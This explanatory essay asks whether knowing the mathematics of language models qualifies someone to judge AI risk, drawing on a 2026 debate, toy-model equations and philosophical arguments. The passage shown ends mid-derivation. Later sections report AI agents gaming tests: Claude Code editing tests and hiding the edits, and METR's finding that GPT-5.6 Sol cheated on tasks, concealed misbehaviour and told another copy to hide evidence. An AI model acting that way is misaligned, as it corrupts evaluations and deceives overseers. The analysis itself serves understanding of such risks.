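# Does understanding the mathematics of AI qualify someone to judge its risks?

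## What is the dispute, and how much mathematics is in it?

Language models such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are computer programs that turn text into numbers, put the numbers through a long series of multiplications and additions, and end with a probability for every word that could come next. The formulas are short and publicly available, and a student who remembers some school algebra can learn them in an afternoon. People disagree about whether knowing them qualifies someone to judge the risks of AI. Some think that anyone who knows the formulas can see that AI poses little danger, while others think that nobody, including the builders, knows enough about these systems to offer that reassurance. The disagreement matters because governments are deciding how tightly to control the technology, and most of the officials and voters concerned have to rely on other people to tell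 them what it is.

People close to both positions met in New York on March 17, 2026, for the American Museum of Natural History (AMNH)'s annual Isaac Asimov Memorial Debate, which was about AI that year. The astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson, who directs the museum's planetarium, moderated. Nate Soares gave the first long answer on danger, according to the transcript in AMNH's *2026 Isaac Asimov Memorial Debate* (2026). Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The "it" is superintelligence, which he defined as AI that is better than the best humans at every mental task. He said that no such system exists yet, but that the leading companies are trying to build one.

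Tyson then asked Cynthia Rush, a statistician at Columbia University who works on the foundations of machine learning, whether superintelligence was real, whether it was within reach, and whether it would kill everyone. She answered that anything seemed possible and that she did not know if it would kill us. When pressed again, she said that a mathematical equation maps a user's question to ChatGPT's output and that "it's still math at the bottom". For that reason she found it hard to see the technology becoming so dangerous, "at least in the short term", since many steps lay in between. Her claim is milder than "it is only mathematics, so it is safe", because she described only what she found hard to imagine over a limited period, though she did give the mathematics as her reason.

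Later in the evening Soares described interpretability research, which tries to find out what procedure a trained model carries out, as an attempt to work out what is going on inside the AI's head. Rush objected that "we already know exactly what's happening with these machines", because someone could write the equation down, though it would take a stack of paper a mile high. (A stack that high has some 16 million sheets, which at 500 numbers a sheet would hold eight billion numbers, about right for a small model.) She then conceded that the equation has many layers, is nonlinear and does not map onto human concepts, and that people therefore find its reasoning hard to interpret. When the talk moved to programming goals into an AI, Soares cut in: "No one's programing. We're growing these things." Rush replied that there was nothing biological about it, and Soares answered that it was not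 like old-school programs either.

Tyson had joked early on that the math might save us, but he closed the evening by siding with Soares. He said that most AI should carry on, but that superintelligence is a lethal branch that no one should build, and that countries should agree on this by treaty. He argued by analogy with the Cold War, in which the prospect of mutual destruction led the nuclear powers to negotiate, and did not use the equations. A clip of these remarks circulated widely, according to TechRadar's *That branch of AI is lethal*, and MIRI, which is Soares's own institute and an interested party, called them a highlight in *Announcing* (2026). Six months later Tyson sounded calmer. TMZ's *Neil deGrasse Tyson Says Not All A.I. Is Bad* (2026) reports that he sees far more good than bad in AI and thinks guardrails are needed at its "edge". The two statements are compatible, since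 the treaty he called for in March would have covered only superintelligence.

### The basic equations

A toy model with three words in its vocabulary shows most of the mathematics that Rush had in mind.

Computers calculate with numbers, so a program first splits the text into words or pieces of words and looks up a list of numbers for each. In a real model, each list has hundreds or thousands of numbers. In the toy model, the whole text "She poured the" is reduced to two numbers, 1 and 2, and the next word can only be tea, milk or sand.

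The model multiplies its inputs by its parameters, or weights, and adds up the results. If the inputs are 1 and 2, the weights 1 and 0.5 give 1 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, and the weights −1 and 0 give −1 × 1 + 0 × 2 = −1. The model then applies a nonlinear step to each sum. A common one leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero, so the 2 stays and the −1 becomes 0. Without this step, there would be no point in stacking layers, because two rounds of multiplying and adding are equivalent to a single round with different weights. A large enough network that includes the step can approximate any continuous relation between inputs and outputs as closely as desired.

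Another round of multiplication gives each candidate word a score:

- tea: 1 × 2 + 3 × 0 = 2
- milk: 0.5 × 2 + (−1) × 0 = 1
- sand: 0 × 2 + 2 × 0 = 0

Written as one formula, with x for the inputs, A for the table of four weights in the first layer and B for the table of six in the last, the toy is

scores = B · max(0, A · x)

and it has ten parameters. To turn scores into probabilities, the model raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total of all three. This keeps every probability positive and makes them add up to 1. Here the total is 7.389 + 2.718 + 1 = 11.107, and the probabilities come out at 0.665 for tea, 0.245 for milk and 0.090 for sand.

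Training needs a measure of how wrong the model's prediction is, called the loss. Suppose the next word in the training text was "milk". The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that word, here −ln 0.245, or 1.41. The loss would be zero if the model had given "milk" a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability falls towards zero.

The gradient is how fast the loss would change if each score went up a little. For this loss, calculus shows that the gradient for a wrong word is its probability, and for the right word it is the probability minus 1. To reduce the loss, training moves each score against its gradient. The table shows one such step of size 1.

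| | tea | milk | sand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Probability | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| Gradient | 0.665 | −0.755 | 0.090 |
| Score after the step | 1.335 | 1.755 | −0.090 |
| Probability after the step | 0.362 | 0.551 | 0.087 |

The probability of "milk" has risen from about 0.24 to 0.55, and the loss has dropped from 1.41 to 0.60.

This example is simplified, because real training cannot change the scores directly. The model computes them each time, so training changes the parameters used to compute them. The chain rule of calculus, applied backwards through the layers, gives the gradient for every parameter. In the toy example, if the first layer stays fixed, a step of size 0.25 on the six weights of the last layer moves the scores by exactly the amounts in the table. The weight of 0.5 in the row for "milk" becomes 0.878.

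An engineer chose the form of the formula, the training text and the size of the step, but nobody chose 0.878, which came from the arithmetic. A real model has billions of such numbers, and training repeats the step over an enormous quantity of text. This is what Soares meant by growing. Rush was right that training involves no biology, and Soares was right that it differs from ordinary programming, in which a person writes each instruction and can usually say what it is for.

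Current language models use the transformer, a 2017 design that adds one major step, called "attention", to this method. For each position in the text, the model computes scores against the earlier positions, turns those scores into shares with the same exponential formula, and mixes in information from the earlier words in proportion to their shares. This is how "fridge" can raise the probability of "milk" after "She opened the fridge and poured the". To write a sentence, the program picks a word according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the whole calculation again.

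Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, described this to the audience as next-word prediction, saying, "That's literally what it's doing." That is an accurate description of the basic training, but it leaves open how much a system has to get right in order to predict well. One panellist, whom the AMNH transcript does not reliably identify, gave the example of the astronomer Tycho Brahe, who looked at the sky each night and wrote down where Mars was. A program that has to predict the next entry in his journal cannot see the sky, so to predict well it would need something equivalent to the laws of planetary motion, which Johannes Kepler found in Brahe's data and Brahe never did. Predicting a person's writing can therefore be harder than writing it. The example shows that training a system only to predict text puts no obvious ceiling on its ability. It does not show that training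 will find the laws, and the speaker granted that what present systems can do is a separate question.

### From predicting words to carrying out tasks

After this training, a model can continue text but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Chris Callison-Burch, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, told the audience that developers add a further phase, post-training, to teach the model to be a helpful and harmless assistant. Part of this phase usually works by reward. The model writes a whole answer, a person or another program grades it, and training makes the words of well-graded answers more probable. The arithmetic hardly changes. Suppose the toy model picks "milk" and receives a reward of 1. In the simplest version of the method, the resulting step is the same as the one in the table. With a reward of −1, every sign flips, and the probability of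 "milk" falls to about 0.08. The difference is that the grader's approval, rather than the next word in an existing text, now determines which words become more probable.

A model can also be given tools. Ordinary software checks its output for commands in an agreed format, such as a web search or a piece of code to run. The software carries out the command and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. Adding notes that are kept between sessions and a loop that runs until the task is finished turns the word predictor into an agent, a system that can take many steps towards a goal. The model still calculates probabilities in the same way at each step, but some of its output now causes the software to send emails or delete files.

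At the debate Rush said that she saw no goal-directed behaviour in current systems, and that larger data sets alone would not produce it. She said it would take "outside scaffolding", meaning engineering around the network. She was right, but engineers had already built a good deal of this scaffolding. At the same debate Callison-Burch spoke of agents that conduct research and called Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, a competent research assistant. The scaffolding also weakens the appeal to the equation, because the equation describes the network but not what the surrounding software allows the network's output to do.

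Schmidt told the audience that a model does not set its own objective: "We say what it wants." This is true in the formula, where the reward comes from outside the model. But Soares had already given an example of a system doing something nobody had asked for. He said that Claude Code, when asked for a program that passes certain tests, will sometimes edit the tests to make them easier to pass. If the training reward was for passing tests, this behaviour is easy to explain, because a grader that only counts passes gives an edited test the same mark as a working program. Soares gave no figure for how often this happens, so his example shows only that the reward can differ from the intention behind it.

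### What counts as danger

In the rest of this report, "AI risk" means the chance and size of harm from AI systems. Some of the panellists' disagreement arose only because they had very different harms in mind.

Present harms are those that AI systems already cause in ordinary use. Latanya Sweeney, a Harvard computer scientist and former chief technology officer at the US Federal Trade Commission, said her class spent a semester questioning ChatGPT and found racist and sexist answers. The company then added a filter so strict that the system would not answer a question about police violence against Black people. Kate Crawford of the University of Southern California cited carbon emissions, workers in Kenya and Malaysia who grade model outputs for as little as two dollars a day, and the use of unreliable systems in ongoing wars. Callison-Burch considered job losses a much more significant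 problem than a killer robot, which he called speculative fiction. None of these harms requires a very capable machine. As ITWeb's *We need AI governance, not superintelligence hype* argues, AI needs no ambitions of its own to do major harm, because an unreliable system with access, authority and too little oversight can be enough.

Misuse is harm that a person intends and AI makes easier. Deepfakes are a familiar example, and Tyson said he had often been the subject of them. A graver example is using AI to design contagious and deadly viruses. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* grants that this could happen, though the essay otherwise opposes alarm. It adds that the risk exists without AI too, and that the same systems could speed up the search for vaccines.

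Catastrophe is harm on the scale of whole societies, up to human extinction. In Soares's version, a system far more capable than people pursues aims that nobody intended and remakes the world in the process, killing people as a side effect rather than out of malice. Schmidt objected that this assumes discoveries nobody has made. He also used a stricter definition of superintelligence than Soares did, requiring it to exceed what all humans can do combined, so the two men were not forecasting quite the same thing. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) separates several forecasts that are often made together: that AI will soon do most of the work of building better AI, that this will quickly produce superintelligence, and that the world will change radically very soon afterwards. He notes that each combines a view about direction with a view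 about speed and scale, but the formulas above do not specify a speed.

These categories overlap because misuse is defined by its cause and catastrophe by its size. An engineered pandemic would be both. It is still useful to ask which one a speaker means. Rush was answering a question about extinction, and her answer doesn't suggest that she thinks hiring software is fair.

### Three claims

"It's still math at the bottom" is a short remark, and it takes several steps to get from there to a verdict on danger. Someone who wants to make the whole journey needs all of the following:

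1. The system is a mathematical function.
2. Whoever knows the form of the function understands the system.
3. Whoever understands the system in this sense can judge how dangerous it is.

Rush did not assert all of this, and her remark about the mile of paper counts against part of it. But her words suggest this argument, and other people make it with fewer caveats.

Nobody on the stage denied that a language model is a function. Strictly, the function outputs probabilities and a random draw then picks the word, but that matters little here. It matters more whether "the system" means the model alone, which is a function, or an agent with a web browser and someone's credit card, in which the function is one of several components.

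It is much less certain that someone who knows a system's form understands the system. The toy model multiplies by A, sets negative numbers to zero, and multiplies by B. Someone could know this and have no idea whether its output favours tea or sand, because that depends on the ten weights. Given the weights as well, a patient person could work out the toy's behaviour by hand. With billions of weights, the same calculation would give the correct output for each input but, as Rush conceded, very little sense of why it came out that way. How far interpretability research has closed this gap is an empirical question.

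Writers who start from the same description of the technology disagree about its danger. For Rush, the mathematics was a reason to stay calm. The essay on misguided panic in Persuasion says that no "realistic understanding of the technology" supports the fear of a machine takeover, though its main argument is about the good that AI might do, which is not a technical matter. Random Lengths News' *The Danger Isn't That AI Is Too Smart—It's That It's Stupid* (2026) also begins from models that generate statistical predictions, but concludes that they threaten catastrophe precisely because they are unintelligent and companies have put them in charge of consequential decisions. In one of its examples, an AI search tool confirmed a con man's claim to be a San Francisco 49ers player because he had spread the lie so widely online. If one premise can support both calm and alarm, the conclusions must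 depend mostly on other premises. Some critics, including a panellist who pointed out that a house cat is just biochemistry but tigers are still real, go further and call the inference from "just math" to "harmless" a fallacy.

People who are alarmed about AI can also appeal to technical knowledge. After Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, warned in 2026 that people could lose control of self-improving systems, Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* quoted the congresswoman Yassamin Ansari, who asked how many more engineers and scientists at the leading companies would have to warn the public before Congress acted. She assumes that people who build the systems are in a position to judge the danger, just as the calm side assumes that people who know the equations are. Andrea Miotti, who founded the campaign group ControlAI, argues in Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to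 Ban Superintelligence* that capabilities are growing much faster than research into understanding and controlling AI. But a lack of understanding does not by itself show how large a danger is. Soares's point about growing has the same limitation. Nobody picks a language model's weights one by one, but that is also true of modern spam filters, which few people worry about.

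## Does being made of simple mathematics make a system safe?

A deflationary argument denies that a system has some ability, or poses some danger, because it is "just" mathematics, statistics or word prediction. The version that ends in reassurance about catastrophe has more steps than people usually say aloud:

1. A language model only does arithmetic in order to predict the next word.
2. Nothing that only does this can reason, plan or pursue a goal.
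3. So a language model cannot reason, plan or pursue a goal.
4. Only something that can do these things could cause a catastrophe.
5. So a language model cannot cause a catastrophe.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject a premise. The first premise is close to true of the network itself, although it leaves out reward training and the software that turns a network into an agent. The fourth premise is plausible for the kind of takeover Soares fears, but less plausible for an engineered virus, where a person supplies the plan. Present harms don't need planning. But the argument depends mostly on the claim that such arithmetic can never amount to reasoning or planning. People tend to leave this step out, perhaps because it seems too obvious to need support.

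The philosophers Millière and Buckner, in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), named this mistake the redescription fallacy. It is the inference that a system lacks a capacity merely because its workings have a simpler, lower-level description. A piano can be described as a collection of hammers that strike strings, yet it can produce harmony. Millière and Buckner were writing about cognition, not danger, but their point also applies wherever a danger is supposed to depend on a mental capacity.

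They accept that such an argument works if it comes with evidence that a system of the kind described is inherently incapable of the thing in question. Mathematics sometimes provides that evidence. For example, if the toy model that chose between tea, milk and sand loses the step that turns negative numbers into zero, no amount of training can make it output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1 and 0 when both are. Without that step, the output for both inputs together is always the sum of the outputs for each alone, so a model that gives 1 for each must give 2 for both. With the step restored, the model can do the task by computing max(0, x − y) + max(0, y − x) for inputs x and y. The limit comes from one particular formula, and calling the model "just math" doesn't establish it, because that description fits both versions.

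A related mistake is the fallacy of composition, which is to assume that a whole must have the properties of its parts. A wall of red bricks is red, but a wall of light bricks can be heavy, and harmlessness seems more like lightness than redness. A single multiplication cannot hurt anyone, but that is little evidence that billions of them are harmless when connected to a bank account. *Aren't AIs "just math"?*, in the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of a photograph of flowers, which a computer stores as ones and zeros although there is nothing numerical about flowers.

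The same page compares "just math" with the claim that human beings are "just biochemistry". Humans landed on the moon and invented nuclear weapons, so a system made of simple parts can be dangerous. But the comparison gives no reason to think that danger is likely, because "just biochemistry" describes yoghurt as well as the inventors of the atomic bomb, and so can't help anyone tell which of them a new system resembles. Another question on the page is why being made of mathematics should stop AI systems from doing harder things tomorrow, when it did not stop them from writing poetry or playing chess. That is a fair question for someone who claims to know where the limit lies, but the lack of a known limit isn't evidence that the next system will be dangerous.

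### Prediction is a training method

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *The Problem of Human Specialness in the Age of AI*, a talk he gave while working on safety at OpenAI, used the name "Justaism" for the habit of dismissing AI by describing it in simple terms. Its followers say that a language model is "justa" next-token predictor (a token is a word or piece of a word) or "justa" gigantic autocomplete, and conclude that an AI takeover is science fiction. Aaronson objects that they confuse the empirical question of whether AI systems will outperform people at every task, or take over from them, with the philosophical question of whether such systems would "truly think". Someone can consistently answer yes to the first and no to the second.

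His distinction suggests a better way to state the missing premise. The reassuring argument depends on language models being unable to do what a planner does, such as finding a series of steps that leads to a result and carrying them out, not on their lacking minds. Observers can check whether models can do this without settling what thinking is.

Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, distinguish the objection "it's just a machine" from the objection "it's just a next-token predictor". In its strongest form, the first defines cognition as human. Logic cannot refute that definition, but the definition does not make a system safer. Against the second, they point out that evolution selected people for reproduction, so by the same reasoning people are "just next-child producers". A simple objective need not produce a simple system.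 They admit that the analogy is imperfect, since the environment in which people evolved may have been richer than text from the internet. They also exempt critics who document specific failures or who work out a theory of what is missing, for example that a system can learn the form of language without its meaning. They do not claim to have shown that language models have cognition.

The essayist Scott Alexander developed the comparison with evolution in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). He thinks the deflationary slogan confuses levels of description, which the table below simplifies.

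| Level | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| What produced the learner | Evolution, which favoured survival and reproduction | Companies in search of profit |
| How the learner learns | Largely by predicting the next sensation | Largely by predicting the next token |
| What it ends up with | Ways to do sums or avoid tigers | Procedures that researchers have only partly worked out |

"Next-token predictor" describes how a language model learns. Whether the model can plan depends on what it has learned. A child may learn to add partly by predicting what the teacher will say after "three plus three is", and still end up able to add. Alexander calls the parallel between brains and language models very close but not exact, and he grants that some differences between their algorithms might matter. He also relies on predictive coding, the theory that the brain organises itself by predicting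 its sensory input. If that theory were wrong, people would no longer be an example of learning by prediction, but how a system learns would still be distinct from what it learns.

### Functions between vector spaces

Some technical writers defend the mathematical description more carefully. Halvar Flake does so in *A non-anthropomorphized view of LLMs* (2025), a much-discussed post on ADD / XOR / ROL, a blog about reverse engineering and mathematics. Flake treats each word as a point in a space with many dimensions, so a text is a path through that space. The model extends the path one point at a time, and if someone fixes the random choices in advance, it is simply a function from one path to another.

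Flake wrote the post after someone responded to his view by saying that a brain is just some proteins and currents. He replied that people differ enormously from a mathematical function like a language model. Natural selection shaped them over hundreds of millions of years, their thinking involves hormones and a constant stream of sensation, and scientists understand almost nothing about how it works. He added that the probability of a given sentence is trivial to calculate for a language model, but nobody can calculate it for a person. He finds it as strange to worry that a model might "wake up" as to worry that a weather simulation might.

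Even if Flake is right about all of this, it doesn't follow that language models are safe, and he does not say that they are. He writes that safety would mean being able to put a bound on the probability of undesirable outputs, and that nobody currently can. The probability of a particular answer is the product of the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it. If the first word has a probability of 0.2 and the second, given the first, has 0.5, the pair has 0.1. The probability of getting any harmful answer is the sum of the probabilities of all the harmful ones. A model with a vocabulary of three words can give only nine two-word answers, and a person could check them all. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and answers of 100 tokens, there are about 10^470 possibilities. Flake also stresses that nobody can specify which of them are harmful except by giving examples.

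Testers can instead run the model many times and count the harmful outputs. But if 1,000 runs produce none, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000 at the usual 95 percent confidence, and that limit holds only for prompts like the ones they tried. Flake adds that for any undesirable output, some prompt maximizes its probability. So a person can know the function exactly and still not know how often it produces harmful output, which they would need to know to judge it safe.

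The comparison with the weather is also less reassuring than it seems, because a weather simulation connected to a dam's floodgates could flood a village without becoming conscious. Flake makes much the same point when he says that anything can happen once someone gives a language model access to a computer's command line.

His real complaint is that words such as "values" and "insider threat" make a mathematical object seem mysterious and muddle the work of controlling it. A position paper, *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (2025), makes a similar argument, drawing on hundreds of thousands of research articles. It grants that human terms are often useful but warns that they can hide other options, for instance when researchers assume that a model has to reason in natural language. Sean Goedecke, in *Why we should anthropomorphize LLMs*, accepts that a language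 model is a function but defends the human terms. Developers train assistants to answer as one consistent character would, so calling one model more obsequious than another concisely and accurately describes how their outputs differ. Both sides have a point, but the choice of words makes little difference to the danger, since an agent that deletes the wrong files does the same damage whether an observer calls this disobedience or an undesirable sequence.

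### Limits of training and brittle abilities

A stronger deflationary argument starts from the fact that training rewards a model only for reducing its loss on the training data, so the model need not learn anything more. In *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, & Co*, the economist Brad DeLong (2025) calls trained networks extremely flexible interpolation functions, meaning functions that estimate values between known examples. He thinks they are too simple for words like "reasoning" and "planning", even as metaphors. If language models only interpolate, they might be excellent at tasks that resemble their training data and useless at others. A system with that limit is unlikely to invent the new technologies on which Soares's scenario depends.

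Millière and Buckner report that networks of the same general kind as language models can memorise millions of examples whose labels researchers assigned at random, so that there was no rule to learn. A language model's good answers may therefore be recall. The extreme case is "Blockhead", a machine that the philosopher Ned Block imagined in 1981, which looks up every reply in a gigantic list that people wrote in advance. Millière and Buckner recommend starting from the hypothesis that language models are Blockheads, and they conclude that the evidence refutes it, because the models also blend patterns from their training into new outputs. They suggest that interpolation may explain much of this flexibility, if the model interpolates between abstract patterns and not individual sentences. So we can't work out the limits of a model's abilities just from the fact that it interpolates.

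Aaronson noted that GPT-2 struggled with grade-school mathematics, that GPT-3.5 could do most of it, and that GPT-4 could probably pass most undergraduate courses in mathematics and science. The biggest differences between these models were the amounts of computing power and training data. Someone who knew only the basic equations could not have predicted this progress, and cannot predict from them where it will end. Hussain and colleagues add that it is often false to say models are "only trained to predict", because they are often trained with rewards too, although prediction still took up the vast majority of the data and computing power when they wrote in 2025.

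Another serious argument is that the abilities are brittle. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) describes a student who does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on everyone else's. The tutor should start to suspect that the student has memorised the answers. By the same reasoning, a language model with a real ability should succeed at every kind of task for which that ability is enough. If it fails at some of them, the ability becomes a worse explanation of its successes.

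Grzankowski and colleagues, two of whom work at Google, think this reasoning is legitimate but often too quick, because a failure can have other causes. Language models have had trouble counting the letter r in "strawberry", but a model may receive the word as three pieces, "str", "aw" and "berry", without direct access to the letters. That is more like poor eyesight than an inability to count. People also make odd mistakes. Many people who are asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark answer "two" without noticing that it was Noah, and we don't conclude that they can't read. These examples show that a single failure is inconclusive, but not that the model has the ability, and a long pattern of failures with no better explanation would still be evidence against it.

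Even well-documented brittleness is only partly reassuring. It would make a long secret plan hard to carry out, because one visible mistake could expose it. But reliability matters less when failed attempts have no consequences. An attack that works 5 percent of the time has a 99.4 percent chance of working at least once in 100 independent attempts.

### Do goals need added engineering?

Rush's argument about goals at the Asimov debate was more specific than her remark about mathematics. According to the AMNH transcript, she defined agency as persistent, self-motivated, goal-oriented behaviour that goes beyond responding to prompts, and she thought it would take scaffolding and not just a bigger network. This is reassuring only if nobody builds that scaffolding or if the resulting agents pursue only what people ask of them. Companies already sell agents, so the reassurance now depends on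 what those agents do.

Some of the best evidence on that is the June evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI agents can do. METR gives an agent software tasks, measures the length of each by how long people need for it, and estimates the agent's 50 percent time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that there were more than 100 tasks, each of which takes people between a few minutes and a day.

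The agent often cheated, so the estimate depended heavily on how METR scored those runs. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In one case the agent hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software.

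| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | – |

An invented example shows how the same behaviour can produce such different results. Suppose an agent attempts a long task ten times, succeeding honestly three times, cheating four times and failing three times. Its success rate is 30 percent if cheating counts as failure, 70 percent if it counts as success, and 50 percent if the tester excludes those runs. The estimated horizon is the task length at which the success rate crosses 50 percent, so the scoring rule can change the estimate greatly.

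METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. The largest far exceeds the longest tasks in the set, and METR judged from other benchmarks and the general trend that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. So it would be wrong to say that cheating made GPT-5.6 Sol over 20 times as capable, but the figures show that cheating was frequent enough on the long tasks to largely determine the result.

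This is strong evidence of unrequested behaviour. At the debate, Schmidt had said that such deception could be stopped by telling the system to do all the steps, which it would then follow. "Sometimes," Soares replied. METR believes that the wording of prompts can affect how often a model cheats, so Schmidt's advice may well help. But METR's definition of cheating includes using strategies that the task disallows, so forbidding a strategy doesn't guarantee that the model will avoid it. METR also reports, partly from incidents that OpenAI shared with it, that the model sometimes concealed its misbehaviour and in some cases tried to instruct another copy to hide the evidence.

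The cheating does not show that the agent had goals in Rush's sense. METR's task supplied the target, and the agent software supplied the means of working towards it over many steps. The three estimates give no evidence of an aim that lasted beyond the task, or of one that the agent would have pursued at the expense of its score. A learned habit of doing whatever makes the tests pass would explain the results equally well. METR says it focused on capabilities, not on alignment (whether a system's aims match what people intend).

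METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had detected and reported such overt misbehaviour, and said it might worry more if future models showed much less of it, because they could have learned to evade detection. That is reasonable, but it will make a low rate of visible cheating in a later model hard to interpret without access to the developer's internal systems. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says their review did not change its conclusions.

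### From reward to drives

Soares drew a larger conclusion from similar behaviour. In his example, a user tells Claude Code that editing the tests was not what anyone wanted. It agrees, tries again, and edits them again, perhaps hiding the change a little better. He inferred that the problem was not missing information and that "some other drive" must be at work, which training to pass tests could have produced. Written out, the route from this to catastrophe also has several steps:

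1. Training makes behaviour that scores well more probable.
2. So a system trained to pass tests will learn to pass them by any means available, including cheating.
3. So it will acquire a drive, an aim that it carries into new situations and pursues against instructions.
4. So a far more capable system of this kind will kill people as a side effect of pursuing its aims.

Only the first of these follows directly from the basic equations. Whether a system learns to cheat depends on whether cheating occurred in training and whether the grader rewarded it. If the grader penalises cheating, training makes it rarer. METR's measurements make it credible that at least one model learned to cheat, but this was not deduced from the training rule.

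Inferring a drive from a habit has the same weakness as inferring "no plans" from "just math", because how a system was trained does not settle what it is like. The repeated editing in Soares's example is evidence against a simple misunderstanding. But a habit too strong for one sentence to correct would produce the same behaviour, and the polite agreement in between may be another habit that training rewarded. Researchers could test whether the cause is a habit or a drive by changing the situation so that cheating no longer improved the score, or by watching whether an agent gave up reward now to keep an opportunity for later. If the agent adapted to such changes and kept working towards the same result, that would be much better evidence of a drive than an edited test.

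The comparison with evolution also makes this inference harder. Alexander mentions a monk who takes a vow of celibacy even though evolution shaped his brain for reproduction. If what a process selects for can differ that much from what its products pursue, nobody can infer from "trained to pass tests" that a system will aim to pass tests, or that it will aim for what its developers intended. Soares could accept this and say that it is his worry, since most of the aims a very capable system might end up with would be bad for people. But that claim about the range of possible aims and how capable such systems will become needs its own evidence, because the rule that raised the probability of "milk" from 0.24 to 0.55 supports neither the claim nor its denial.

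## What does someone who knows the equations still not know?

Someone can know a rule completely and still be unable to say what it will produce, even when the rule is far simpler than a language model. Take a number x between 0 and 1, multiply it by 1 − x, multiply the result by 4, and then keep doing the same to each new answer:

x → 4x(1 − x)

From 0.3, the first step gives 4 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.84 and the second gives 4 × 0.84 × 0.16 = 0.5376. The table compares this sequence with one that starts a millionth higher.

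| Step | Start at 0.300000 | Start at 0.300001 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300000 | 0.300001 | 0.000001 |
| 5 | 0.087945 | 0.087926 | 0.000020 |
| 10 | 0.043422 | 0.042968 | 0.000454 |
| 15 | 0.176954 | 0.150514 | 0.026440 |
| 20 | 0.941785 | 0.033125 | 0.908659 |

After ten steps the two sequences still agree to three decimals, but by step 20 one is near the top of the range and the other near the bottom. The gap doubles on average with each step, and twenty doublings turn a gap of a millionth into about one. Measuring the starting value more precisely doesn't help much, because each extra decimal place extends the forecast by only about three steps.

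The lesson is limited, because the same rule makes some things very predictable. From almost any starting value, the long-run average is 0.5 and the sequence spends about a fifth of its steps below 0.1. Mathematicians can derive both facts without running the sequence. A language model also differs from this example because the computer stores its input text exactly, so nobody has to estimate it. Anyone with the weights can run the model to see how it scores the next word after a particular prompt. But they usually want to know how it will behave on all the prompts that nobody has run.

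### Checking every input

Mathematics can sometimes answer that kind of question too, as the toy model that chose between tea, milk and sand shows.

The model's middle layer has two values, p and q. It scores tea as p + 3q, milk as 0.5p − q, and sand as 2q. The nonlinear step keeps p and q from being negative, which proves that tea's score is never lower than the other two for any of the infinitely many possible inputs.

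The proof no longer holds after a single training step. That step raised milk's 0.5 to 0.878 and lowered tea's 1 to 0.667, so milk now wins whenever q is zero and p is not, even though the formula has the same form.

In a larger network of this kind, each unit in the middle layers is either on (its sum is positive) or off (the step has set it to zero). Once a checker fixes which units are on, the network only multiplies and adds, and the checker can easily find out whether a bad output is possible. But a large network can have too many on-off patterns to check one by one. Two units have 4 patterns, while 300 units have up to 2^300, or about 2 × 10^90, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

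Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that it is NP-complete to decide whether any input within given limits makes such a network produce a given kind of output. If somebody finds such an input, anyone can confirm it quickly by running the network. But no known method is sure to find one, or rule one out, in a reasonable time for every network. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists, though nobody has proved it.

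This result concerns the worst case, and particular networks can be much easier to verify. The same researchers verified several safety properties of networks with 300 such units, designed to advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. Other methods give up exactness and calculate outer limits on what a network can output, which may be enough to prove that it is safe. An NP-complete problem can also be solved given enough time, unlike an undecidable one, which no procedure can answer in every case. A finite network has a finite number of patterns, so a computer could eventually check them all. With language models, Flake pointed out, a difficulty arises before any checking starts, because nobody can write down exactly which answers count as harmful, and a checker needs that definition to test against.

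### A network that adds

Another approach is to find the procedure that the weights carry out. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) did this for a small transformer they had trained to add two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder when the sum is divided by 113. Hours on a clock work in a similar way, so ten o'clock plus five hours is three o'clock. In the network's arithmetic, 100 + 50 is 37. The researchers trained the network on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers.

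The network soon got every training pair right but did badly on pairs it had not seen, because it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs climbed to nearly 100 percent. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking. By then the network had a general method that nobody had given it. The researchers could read all of its roughly 225,000 weights, but they could not tell what the method was just by reading them, so they had to reverse-engineer it.

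It turned out to involve going round a circle. The network converts each number a into an angle wa, where w is 2πk/113 for some whole number k, and represents the angle by its cosine and sine. To add two numbers, it combines their angles using identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

It then scores every candidate answer c by turning back through the angle for c:

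cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

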